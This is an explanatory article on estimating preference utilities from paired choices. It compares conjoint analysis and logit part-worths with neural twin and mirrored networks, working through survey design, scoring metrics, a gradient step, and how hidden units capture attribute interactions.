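# Learning Utilities from Pairwise Choices: Neural Networks Compared with Conjoint Analysis

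## What does conjoint analysis estimate, and how?

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much people value each feature of a product, service or policy. Respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that combine several features, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate a numerical value for each feature. Companies use these values to design and price products. The method has also spread beyond marketing. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) cites work on medical treatments, immigration, election candidates and care robots for older people.

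The usual conjoint model values an option by adding up the values of its features. This is convenient but may be wrong, because people can care about combinations of features. For example, a buyer might like a stiff suspension in a small sports car but dislike it in a van. Neural choice models instead learn a more flexible function from the choices. How much they can improve on the additive model depends on what that model leaves out.

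### The survey

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, introduce the method with a car dealer who wants to know what buyers look for in a sedan. The features that vary (brand, size, colour, price) are the attributes, and the values that an attribute can take are its levels. In choice-based conjoint, now the standard form, the researcher shows a respondent two or more cars side by side and the respondent picks one. Many health economists call the same thing a discrete choice experiment. A very small version, with two attributes of two levels each, would put questions like this one:

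| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Automatic | Manual |
| Engine | Small | Large |

Each column is an option. (Other authors write "profile" or "alternative".)

Real surveys have more rows, but not many more. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, reports a median of five attributes and 12 questions per respondent, with a range of 6 to 24 questions. Most of the lung cancer studies reviewed in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* used four to seven attributes with two to four levels each. A dozen either-or answers provide very little information about one person's values, so analysts either pool the respondents and estimate one set of average values, or use hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each respondent's own values and pulls them towards the population's.

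There are far more possible questions than anyone could answer. The survey in *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* had three attributes with two levels and three with three levels, which makes 2³ × 3³ = 216 possible options and 23,220 possible pairs. The researchers used software to pick 16 pairs that would make the estimates precise, and each patient answered eight of them. Each patient also answered two test questions, one with a plainly best option and one that repeated an earlier pair, so the researchers could spot people who were clicking at random.

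A common alternative, described in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), is to draw the attribute levels of every option at random. Both methods are meant to make the attributes vary separately. On a dealer's lot, large engines come with high fuel consumption, so it is hard to tell from sales records which of the two a buyer cared about. In a survey, the researcher can pair a large engine with low consumption and observe whether people choose it.

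The layout may also affect how respondents choose. Brauner warns that a table with one attribute per row can lead them to judge the attributes one at a time, whereas in a showroom they would judge the car as a whole. Some respondents look at only one or two rows. If the table strongly encourages separate judgements, respondents will be more likely to add up the attributes' values, as the standard model assumes, and a more flexible model will have fewer interactions between attributes to find.

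### Where the method came from

Conjoint analysis takes its name from "conjoint measurement", a theory in mathematical psychology that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. They worked out when a ranking of combinations is enough to assign a number to each component so that the sums of these numbers reproduce the ranking. According to Quirk's *A short history of conjoint analysis*, the marketing professor Paul Green saw that this might explain how buyers make complex purchases. Green and Vithala Rao introduced the idea to marketing in a 1971 article. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled the article as a first attempt to explore the technique's potential in marketing. Respondents in those early studies typically ranked or rated cards that each described a full product.

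The choice model came from economics. Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, built the logit model on ideas from Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, as he recounts in ACCESS Magazine. Luce also helped develop the theory of conjoint measurement.

### Part-worths

Before fitting anything, the analyst turns each option into a row of zeros and ones, with one column per level. The column for "automatic" holds a 1 if the car is an automatic and a 0 if it is not. The standard model then gives the option a utility, a number that is higher for options that people choose more often:

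$$V(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the option has level $j$ of attribute $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the part-worth of that level, the amount it adds to the option's utility. Since a car has exactly one gearbox and one engine, the double sum adds up one part-worth per attribute.

Choices reveal part-worths only up to an additive constant for each attribute, as *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) notes for its own conjoint model. Adding 5 to the part-worths of both "automatic" and "manual" raises every car's utility by 5 and changes no choice. Dummy coding fixes the constant by setting one level of each attribute to zero and measuring the others against it, so "an automatic is worth 0.8" means 0.8 more than a manual. Effects coding instead makes the part-worths of each attribute sum to zero, so the same preference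 appears as +0.4 for automatic and −0.4 for manual. In *Dummy and effects coding variables in discrete choice analysis*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2022) showed that the two codings are equivalent and found that a sizeable number of published articles had misinterpreted effects-coded results. For example, reading the +0.4 as the gain from switching from a manual to an automatic would understate that gain by half.

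This linear model gives every level its own column, so the part-worths of three prices can fall in uneven steps, or even rise and then fall. The analyst loses this flexibility only by entering an attribute as a plain number, as *Eliciting Preferences for the Uptake of Smoking Cessation Apps* does with cost. Its utility function has separate weights for the levels of developer, star rating, description and images, but a single weight per pound of cost, which is handy later for working out willingness to pay. However, the additive model doesn't allow the value of one attribute to depend on the level of another.

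### From utilities to choice probabilities

If people always took the option with the higher $V$, a single odd answer would refute the model. Random utility theory allows for odd answers by adding an error term to each option, $U = V + \varepsilon$. The error stands for whatever the researcher did not measure, a passing mood or a misread row included. The respondent picks A when $U_A$ exceeds $U_B$, so

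$$P(A) = \Pr(V_A + \varepsilon_A > V_B + \varepsilon_B) = \Pr(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < V_A - V_B)$$

To get a number out of this, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the errors. The logit model assumes that they are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, a single hump with a longer tail to the right. The attraction is largely mathematical. As lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, set out, the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability has a simple formula. With the scale of the errors set to 1, the probability that the difference falls below $z$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Putting $V_A - V_B$ in place of $z$ gives

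$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

For more than two options, the same assumption makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{V}$. McFadden also proved the converse in 1974, that the logit formula implies errors of this kind, as Kenneth Train recounts in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). In *Probabilistic Choice Models* (2023), the economist Heckman also covers probit and nested logit models, which address some of the assumption's drawbacks. The best-known drawback is that a third option cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, however closely it resembles one of them. This matters little in a survey of pairs, which has no third option.

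Now put the part-worths back in. The difference in utility is

$$V_A - V_B = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_{A,ij} - x_{B,ij})$$

and the whole model turns out to be an ordinary logistic regression. Its inputs are the differences between the two rows of zeros and ones, its output is whether the respondent picked A, and it has no intercept. Any level that both options share cancels out. This is the main-effects logit, the baseline for most of the comparisons with neural networks.

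Suppose an automatic gearbox adds 0.8 to a car's utility and a large engine adds 0.3, while a manual gearbox and a small engine add nothing. Car A in the table above, the small automatic, has utility 0.8, and car B, the manual with the large engine, has 0.3. The difference is 0.5, and $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$ is 0.62, so about 62 respondents in 100 should pick car A. If car A had the large engine and car B the small one, the difference would be 1.1 and the probability 0.75. If both cars had the same engine, the probability of choosing the automatic would be 0.69.

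Estimation works backward from choices to part-worths. If 690 of 1,000 respondents pick the automatic when the engines match, its part-worth is the logarithm of the odds, ln(690/310), or 0.80. When many attributes vary at once, no single pair isolates one part-worth, so the computer searches for the set of part-worths that makes all the observed choices together most probable. This procedure is called maximum likelihood.

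Because the scale of the errors is set to 1, part-worths are measured in units of noise. If a second group of respondents had the same tastes but answered more carelessly, their choices would be closer to fifty-fifty and all their estimated part-worths would shrink towards zero. The ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 would stay the same, but comparing one group's 0.8 with another group's 0.5 could be misleading.

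### Interactions

Go back to the two cars with matching engines. In the main-effects logit the automatic wins with probability 0.69 whether both engines are small or both are large, because the engine cancels out. Real buyers may not behave like that. Say that an automatic is worth 0.8 in a car with a small engine and 1.4 in a car with a large one. This is an interaction: the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. To represent it, the analyst multiplies two columns and gives the product its own weight:

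$$V = 0.8\,x_{\text{auto}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{large}} + 0.6\,x_{\text{auto}}\,x_{\text{large}}$$

The product is 1 only for cars that have both features. With this term, the automatic wins 69% of the time when both cars have small engines and 80% when both have large ones. An analyst who left the term out and fitted the model to equal numbers of both pairs would get 75% for each, too high for small engines and too low for large ones. A larger sample would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

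Analysts use the same technique to let tastes differ between groups of people. *HIV testing preferences among long distance truck drivers in Kenya* multiplied the attribute levels by driver traits, such as whether the driver had ever taken an HIV test.

To include an interaction in logistic regression, the researcher has to suspect it and add the product column before fitting. Researchers often decide whether to include interactions even earlier, before the survey starts. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on survey design, puts this decision at the outset because it affects which pairs the survey needs. In the kidney survey, for example, the six attributes need 9 part-worths once one level of each is set to zero. All the two-way interactions would need another 33 weights, and the three-way ones 63 more. But the survey's 16 pairs supply only 16 choice shares, too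 few to estimate even the 42 free weights for the part-worths and two-way interactions without some outside assumption. The researchers assumed that the interactions were negligible.

Conjoint studies commonly leave out interactions. *Preferences for Genetic Testing to Predict the Risk of Developing Hereditary Cancer* reports that all seven studies it reviewed used main-effects designs and only two included interactions. Omitting a real interaction can also distort the part-worths, because its effect shifts the estimates for the terms that the model includes. Neural networks are also limited by the survey design. If the pairs in a survey hold no information about a combination of attribute levels, a network's prediction for that combination comes from how the network was built, not from the respondents.

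The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 45 two-way products and 120 three-way ones, while twenty give 190 and 1,140. Zhang and colleagues also worked with data from the Moral Machine, a crowdsourced study in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Those data have 42 input columns, which make 861 pairs and 11,480 triples, and Zhang and colleagues call it impractical to test every hypothesis. Besides taking computing time, so many tests would produce false positives. If none of the triples mattered and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 570 would still look significant by chance.

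Nonlinear effects raise a similar difficulty when an attribute enters the model as a plain number. A choice model can include a nonlinear effect of price or travel time, but the modeller must specify it, as Salvadé and Hillel (2026) point out in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, and there are too many possible curves for a manual search to guarantee finding the best one, which is the argument for using an algorithm to search instead.

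### How to score a choice model

A flexible enough model can fit the choices it was trained on almost perfectly by fitting the noise in them. Researchers therefore use a held-out test: they set some choices aside, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions on the choices they set aside. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained on roughly 70% of their data and tested on 30%. If answers from the same person fall on both sides of the split, the test measures how well the model predicts further choices by people already in the training data. To measure how well it predicts the choices of new people, researchers have to hold out whole respondents.

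Three scores recur in the comparisons, and four held-out choices are enough to work through all of them:

| Pair | Model's probability for car A | Respondent picked | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | A | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | B | 0.8 |

Accuracy is the share of choices that the model predicts correctly at a fixed cutoff, usually 0.5. The model predicts car A in the first three pairs and car B in the fourth. Only its prediction for pair 3 is wrong, so its accuracy is 75%.

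AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cutoff varies. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Here a positive case is a pair in which the respondent picked car A. Both positives (0.9 and 0.7) score above both negatives (0.6 and 0.2), so all four comparisons are correct and the AUC is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

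Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice actually made. For the four pairs, −ln 0.9, −ln 0.7, −ln 0.4 and −ln 0.8 average to 0.40. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives car A a probability of 0.99 and the respondent picks car B, the loss on that pair is 4.6. The fitting procedure also minimises log loss, which is the same as maximising the likelihood, as Salvadé and Hillel note.

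If the model's probability for pair 3 falls from 0.6 to 0.49, accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The AUC stays the same because the order of the four pairs has not changed, and log loss improves from 0.40 to 0.34. A large gain in accuracy with no gain in AUC can therefore come from small shifts in probability across the cutoff, even when the model is no better at ranking which choices are more likely.

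None of the scores can be perfect on real choices, either. Suppose the part-worths of 0.8 and 0.3 were exactly right, and an analyst used them to predict the choice between the small automatic and the manual with the large engine. The best strategy would be to predict the automatic every time, which would be correct 62% of the time. The log loss would be 0.66, barely better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that people can decide differently about the same scenario on different occasions, which helps explain why their own baseline's scores look low beside those for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. An accuracy in the sixties may reflect a poor model or just a close choice, and only comparing models on the same held-out choices can begin to show which.

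## How does a neural network learn utilities from paired choices?

The simplest neural choice model keeps the logistic function of the main-effects logit but replaces the sum of part-worths with a neural network.

A neural network is a formula made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In a choice model, the first units take in an option's row of zeros and ones, later units take in the results of earlier ones, and the last unit produces a single number. The units between the input and the last unit form the hidden layers. The weights usually start at small random values, and training adjusts them to make the predictions fit the observed choices better.

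### The twin network

Write $v(x)$ for the number that the network gives to option $x$. The probability that a respondent picks A over B is then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v(x_A) - v(x_B))}}$$

This model is called a twin or Siamese network because diagrams show it as two identical networks side by side, one for each option. The two halves share every weight, so the computer stores one network and runs it twice, on car A and then on car B. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) used a twin network to recover an expert's utility function from comparisons. They point out that a materials scientist may find it extremely hard to work out a molecule's potential energy but much easier to tell which of two molecules is more stable.

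The design goes back to *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), in which Tesauro trained a network to choose backgammon moves as a human expert would. An earlier version had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, but scoring every legal move takes a lot of time, and experts don't naturally think in scores. Tesauro instead recorded which move the expert chose and trained the network to rate the resulting position above those the rejected moves would have produced. A conjoint survey collects the same kind of data, since respondents pick a car without scoring it.

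In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) combined a network of this kind with the logistic function and log loss. They called it RankNet and used it to rank web pages for a search engine. The twin network described here is RankNet applied to cars instead of web pages.

### One training step

Suppose the network currently assigns the utilities from the logit example, 0.8 to the small automatic (car A) and 0.3 to the manual with the large engine (car B), so P(A) is 0.62. If a respondent picks car A, the log loss on this choice is −ln 0.62, or 0.47.

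Training needs to know how the loss would change if the difference in scores changed a little. Write $d$ for the difference and let $y$ be 1 if the respondent picked A and 0 if they picked B. Then the slope of the loss, or gradient, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = P(A) - y$$

Here the gradient of the loss with respect to the utility difference is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. The minus sign means that a larger difference would lower the loss, and the size of the gradient determines how strongly training pushes the difference up. If the respondent had picked car B, the gradient would have been +0.62, which would push the difference down more strongly because the model gave car B a lower probability.

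The next task is to turn the push on the difference into a change in each weight. For any weight $\theta$ in the network, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \big(P(A) - y\big)\left(\frac{\partial v(x_A)}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial v(x_B)}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Burges and colleagues note that the gradient is always a term for one option minus a term for the other, multiplied by a factor that depends on both. The computer therefore runs each option through the network, stores the intermediate results, and subtracts one term from the other.

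A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the hidden unit compute $h = \max(0,\ a_1 x_{\text{auto}} + a_2 x_{\text{large}})$ and let the score be $v = c\,h$. With the starting weights in the table below, $h$ is 1.6 for car A and 0.6 for car B, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.3. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. The step size depends on the learning rate, which is 0.1 here.

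| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (automatic) | 1.600 | −0.378 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.189 | 1.619 |
| $a_2$ (large engine) | 0.600 | −0.378 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = +0.189 | 0.581 |
| $c$ (output) | 0.500 | −0.378 × (1.6 − 0.6) = −0.378 | 0.538 |

The new scores are 0.87 and 0.31. Although the respondent rejected car B, its score has gone up slightly because both cars use the weight $c$. This does no harm because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which has grown from 0.50 to 0.56. The probability of the observed choice rises from 0.62 to 0.64.

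Training tends to bring the predicted probability of a choice to the share of people who made it, as far as the answers to other pairs allow. Suppose that 1,000 people answer this question and 620 of them pick car A. When P(A) is 0.62, the 620 upward pushes of 0.38 add up to about 236, and so do the 380 downward pushes of 0.62, so the difference stays where it is. If everyone picked car A, all the pushes would be upward and the difference would keep growing.

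Real training repeats this step many times, usually on small batches of choices. A full pass through the data is an epoch. Burges and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.001 and halved it whenever the average error rose from one epoch to the next. They then kept the version of the network that made the fewest errors on a separate validation set, which helps avoid fitting noise. The log loss of a logit model has no local minima, or low points where training can get stuck, above its lowest value, so gradient descent can find the best part-worths. The loss of a network with hidden layers can have many, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the lowest one. Two runs from different starting weights can give somewhat different utilities for the same cars.

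### Without a hidden layer, it is the logit model

Without a hidden layer, the inputs feed directly into the last unit, and the score becomes $v(x) = b + \sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}x_{ij}$, where $b$ is the bias. Subtracting one score from the other removes $b$ and leaves exactly the utility difference in the main-effects logit, so the weights are the part-worths.

Minimising log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, so gradient descent arrives at the estimates that ordinary conjoint software would give, once the analyst has fixed one level of each attribute at zero. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) sets out the same equivalence for choices among more than two options, and credits Bentz and Merunka with a version from 2000. *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings* (2021) points out that the analyst can still get standard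 errors and confidence intervals for the weights from the curvature of the loss.

Comparing a main-effects logit with a twin network therefore tests what the hidden layers add, provided that both use the same inputs. Sometimes they add nothing. Tesauro reported results for comparison networks with no hidden units, in which 289 inputs describing the board fed directly into the output. On the largest and hardest group of test positions, the network picked the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier network that had a hidden layer and about 8,000 weights but learned from scores. Adding hidden units to the comparison network did not improve it, which Tesauro found surprising and could not explain.

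Burges and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data, where they knew the true utility function. Each item had 50 numerical features, and a random network with ten hidden units determined the correct ranking. They trained one network without a hidden layer and another with five hidden units, and measured the percentage of test pairs that each put in the right order:

| Items in the training data | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
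|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 82.4 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Five hidden units | 82.3 | 88.8 | 96.9 | 97.7 |

With 500 items, which make about 10,000 pairs, the hidden layer still did not improve performance. With 2,500 items, it improved performance by seven percentage points, and by then the linear network had almost stopped improving.

But even with 12,500 items, the hidden layer never gained more than 0.3 points when a random polynomial with products of two and three features determined the ranking. Five hidden units were probably too few for such a complicated function. These tests also had no noise in the answers, whereas survey respondents are inconsistent, so a survey would likely need more pairs than these tests did before a hidden layer helped.

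### What choices reveal about the utilities

As with part-worths, adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The bias of the last unit is such a constant. It adds equally to both scores, so its gradient is always zero and training leaves it at its initial value. The zero point of $v$ is therefore arbitrary, and so is any statement that depends on it. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, car A appears to have 167% more utility than car B, but adding 5 to both scores reduces the figure to 9%. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns about percentages of this kind. A simple remedy is to choose a reference car, subtract its score from all the others, and report only these differences.

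Paired choices can determine the scores up to one arbitrary constant only if the pairs link all the options together. If a survey only paired petrol cars with petrol cars and electric cars with electric cars, adding 5 to the score of every electric car would change none of the fitted probabilities. The network would still output a probability for a petrol car against an electric one, but the respondents would have given no direct evidence for it.

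Facts about the respondent can cancel out too. If an analyst feeds a person's age into the network along with each car's attributes, any part of the score that depends on age alone is the same for both cars and disappears from the difference between their scores. Age can affect the prediction only by changing how much an attribute is worth, for example if older buyers value an automatic gearbox more.

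The scale of $v$, like that of part-worths, depends on how consistently people choose. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all utilities by a positive number has the same effect on choice probabilities as multiplying the chooser's sensitivity to utility by that number. A utility difference of 0.5 with noise of scale 1 gives a probability of 0.62, and so does a difference of 1.0 with noise of scale 2. The paper fixes the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1, so that sensitivity can be estimated separately. The usual twin network instead fixes the scale of the noise at 1, as the logit model does, and lets the scale of the scores adjust.

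The noise also makes it possible to measure the size of a difference in utility. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes how a person gives the same answer every time as response error vanishes, and answers essentially at random as it grows. Without error, choices reveal only which car has the higher utility, so any function that puts the cars in the same order fits equally well. Huang and colleagues assume an error-free expert, and therefore conclude that their network can learn the expert's function only up to a transformation that preserves the order. With noisy respondents, the percentages choosing each car also indicate how large the differences are. If 62% choose one car over another and 75% choose a third car over a fourth, the logit model puts the differences at 0.5 and 1.1.

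Those sizes still depend on the logistic function. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* separates the scale of the noise, which is a convention, from the shape of its distribution, which is an assumption about people. Suppose one car is chosen over the other 62% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another. The logistic curve makes the utility difference in the second pair about 9 times that in the first, while a normal curve, as in the probit model, makes it about 7.5 times. The two curves hardly differ for choices closer to fifty-fifty.

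Flexible networks have a further problem with scale. In many surveys only a few people, perhaps just one, answer any given pair. If that one person picked car A, the gradient on the pair is P(A) − 1, which never reaches zero. Its size is still 0.05 when A's score is 3 higher than the other car's, and 0.007 when it is 5 higher. A network with enough weights to fit each pair separately can keep widening these differences, so their size depends more on how long training ran than on how consistently people chose. The order of the cars may still be roughly right, but the probabilities will be too close to 0 and 1, which raises log loss on held-out choices. Analysts deal with this by stopping training early or penalizing large weights.

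With enough data, a twin network can get close to the true choice probabilities, and so to the true utilities up to a constant. Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the network's error that shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, if the true function is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the lowest loss. The bound shrinks more slowly when there are more inputs. Halving it takes 4 times as many pairs with two inputs and 32 times as many with eight, under one moderate setting of the smoothness terms in their formula and ignoring a logarithmic factor. Because the guarantee is about very large samples, it gives little assurance for a study with a few hundred respondents.

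Developers of language models use the same loss to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to what people prefer. The two options are answers to the same prompt, and their text takes the place of the attribute list. Developers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features from the language model, the method reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as in conjoint analysis, but with 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. Both answers share a prompt, much as both cars share a respondent, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes none of the preference probabilities (*From Approximation to Emergence*,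 2026). Training on such pairs therefore gives no basis for comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 2 on another.

### Networks that take both options at once

A more obvious approach is a concatenation network. The analyst joins the two rows of zeros and ones into one long row and trains a single network on it to output the probability that the respondent picked the car on the left. One of the two ConjointNet designs by Zhang and colleagues works this way, but uses a compressed code for each option instead of the raw row.

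A concatenation network has separate weights for the left and right positions, so its predictions can depend on which car comes first. Suppose it gives car A a probability of 0.62 when car A is on the left. If the cars are swapped, car B is on the left and should get 0.38. This property, where swapping the options turns $p$ into $1 - p$, is called antisymmetry. But an unconstrained network could output 0.45 for car B, which would leave car A with 0.55 instead of 0.62. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), in *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems*, note that training on pairs in random order can reduce such errors but does not guarantee eliminating them.

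Some of the dependence on order may be real, since a few respondents may tend to click on the left. A twin network can allow for this if the analyst adds a constant to the difference in scores. With a constant of 0.2, the left-hand car of an identical pair has a 0.55 probability of being chosen. To predict preferences for the cars themselves, the analyst would set the constant back to zero.

For conjoint analysis, the lack of a utility for each option is a bigger drawback. A concatenation network can predict choices well, but Huang and colleagues rejected it because it would have taught them nothing about the expert's utility function. Ranking options also takes many more predictions. A twin network can rank all the possible options in the kidney survey by computing 216 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 23,220 predictions. Tesauro pointed out that finding only the best option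 takes far fewer, because the computer can go through the list once, comparing each option with the best so far and keeping the better one. But if the predictions are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the winner depends on the order of the list.

Tesauro's solution was to keep the two halves of the network apart until the very end, so that each position comes down to one real number. Real numbers always have a consistent order, so the comparisons do too. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise learning to rank by neural networks revisited*, turned this reasoning into a theorem that covers a wider class of models. Let $f$ be any model that gives each option one number or a list of several, and apply the same $f$ to both options. Take the difference and pass it through a single output unit with weights $w$, no bias, and a function $\tau$ that keeps the sign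 of its input and satisfies $\tau(-z) = -\tau(z)$. The output is

$$r(x,y) = \tau\big(w \cdot f(x) - w \cdot f(y)\big) = \tau\big(g(x) - g(y)\big)$$

where $g(x) = w \cdot f(x)$ is a single number, even if $f$ produces a long list. A positive $r$ means that the model ranks $x$ above $y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of the difference and hence of $r$, which is antisymmetry. An option compared with itself gets 0. And if $g(x)$ is at least $g(y)$ and $g(y)$ is at least $g(z)$, then $g(x)$ is at least $g(z)$, so the ranking cannot go round in a circle. The logistic function runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, but the proof carries over, because doubling its output and subtracting 1 gives a function of the required kind.

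The antisymmetry in the theorem lets the analyst always enter the chosen option first and the rejected one second during training. An ordinary concatenation network trained on such data could achieve almost zero loss by outputting a probability near 1 for every pair, without learning anything about cars. The twin network can lower its loss only by scoring the chosen cars higher than the rejected ones.

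The network's ranking is guaranteed to be consistent, but it may not be accurate. Köppel and colleagues note that if the true preferences rank only some of the options against each other, the network will still extend them to a complete ranking.

A network that takes both options at once can also have the symmetry built in. *SortNet* (Rigutini, Papini and colleagues, 2023) does this by sharing weights between pairs of hidden units. Each hidden unit has a mirror unit, which applies the first unit's left-hand weights to the right-hand option and vice versa. The network has two outputs, one for each option winning, and the mirror unit's connections to them are also swapped. When the options swap places, each unit swaps values with its mirror, and the two outputs swap values too. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, become 0.4 and 0.7. The outputs aren't strictly probabilities, because they need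 not add up to 1, but the predicted winner is the same in either order.

Mirrored networks lose little flexibility. Rigutini and colleagues prove that if ordinary networks with one hidden layer can approximate every function in some class, then mirrored networks can approximate every function in that class that has the swap symmetry. They prove this by taking an ordinary network that approximates half of the target function and adding its mirror image, which supplies the other half and doubles the number of hidden units. However, SortNet does not rule out circular rankings. When they sorted the same objects from different starting orders and with different sorting methods, the results were identical in most cases and otherwise differed by one to five positions in a thousand.

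Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning*, achieve antisymmetry more simply, by running a joint network $h$ on the pair in both orders and subtracting one result from the other. If $h(A,B)$ is 0.7 and $h(B,A)$ is 0.2, the difference is 0.5, and the logistic function would turn it into a probability of 0.62. In the opposite order, the difference is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. The model does not have to score each car separately, so it can also represent circular choices, which no single utility function can fit.

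## How does a network capture interactions between attributes?

Imagine buyers who want either a sporty car or a roomy family car. They like sports suspension in an ordinary car, and they like a third row of seats in an ordinary car, but a seven-seater with hard suspension is no better to them than a car with neither feature. Their utilities are:

| | Two rows of seats | Three rows of seats |
|---|---|---|
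| Standard suspension | 0 | 1 |
| Sports suspension | 1 | 0 |

Suppose many such buyers answer all six pairs of these four cars equally often. The car with sports suspension wins 73% of the time when both cars have two rows, but 27% when both have three. The seats cancel out of the main-effects logit in both pairs, so the model has to give sports suspension the same probability of winning in each. The best compromise is 50%, which means a part-worth of zero for the suspension. The third row gets a part-worth of zero by the same reasoning. The cars in the remaining two pairs have equal utility, so the model's prediction of 50% is correct there.

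The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Someone who knew the true utilities could achieve a log loss of 0.62 and predict 65% of the choices correctly.

A network needs only one hidden unit to fix this. Write ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) for the function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let $x_1$ be 1 for sports suspension and $x_2$ be 1 for a third row. Then

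$$v(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

reproduces all four utilities exactly:

| Car | $x_1 + x_2$ | Hidden unit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports suspension only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third row only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The bias of −1 keeps the hidden unit at zero until both features are present. In this formula, the inputs also feed directly into the output. A network without such direct connections needs two hidden units. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), computes the same pattern, called exclusive or (XOR), as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The chapter also explains that the ReLU matters because if hidden units only added up their inputs, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, however many layers it had.

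### Larger combinations, thresholds and vetoes

When x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals their product, so a hidden unit that computes it can replace the interaction column that an analyst would add by hand. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals the product of three such features, because it is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise.

Extra layers can combine the outputs of earlier ones. Suppose a buyer wants either a small electric car or a large hybrid. Two units in the first hidden layer can detect these combinations, with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$. The next layer can then compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$, which is 1 if either combination is present and 0 otherwise.

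Attributes can interact only if they feed into the same hidden unit somewhere before the output. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove this for ordinary layered networks in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. If the suspension and the seats fed into separate sets of units that never joined, their contributions would be added at the output. Sharing a unit doesn't guarantee an interaction, though. The textbook's first unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), receives both features, but their sum is never negative, so the unit outputs it unchanged.

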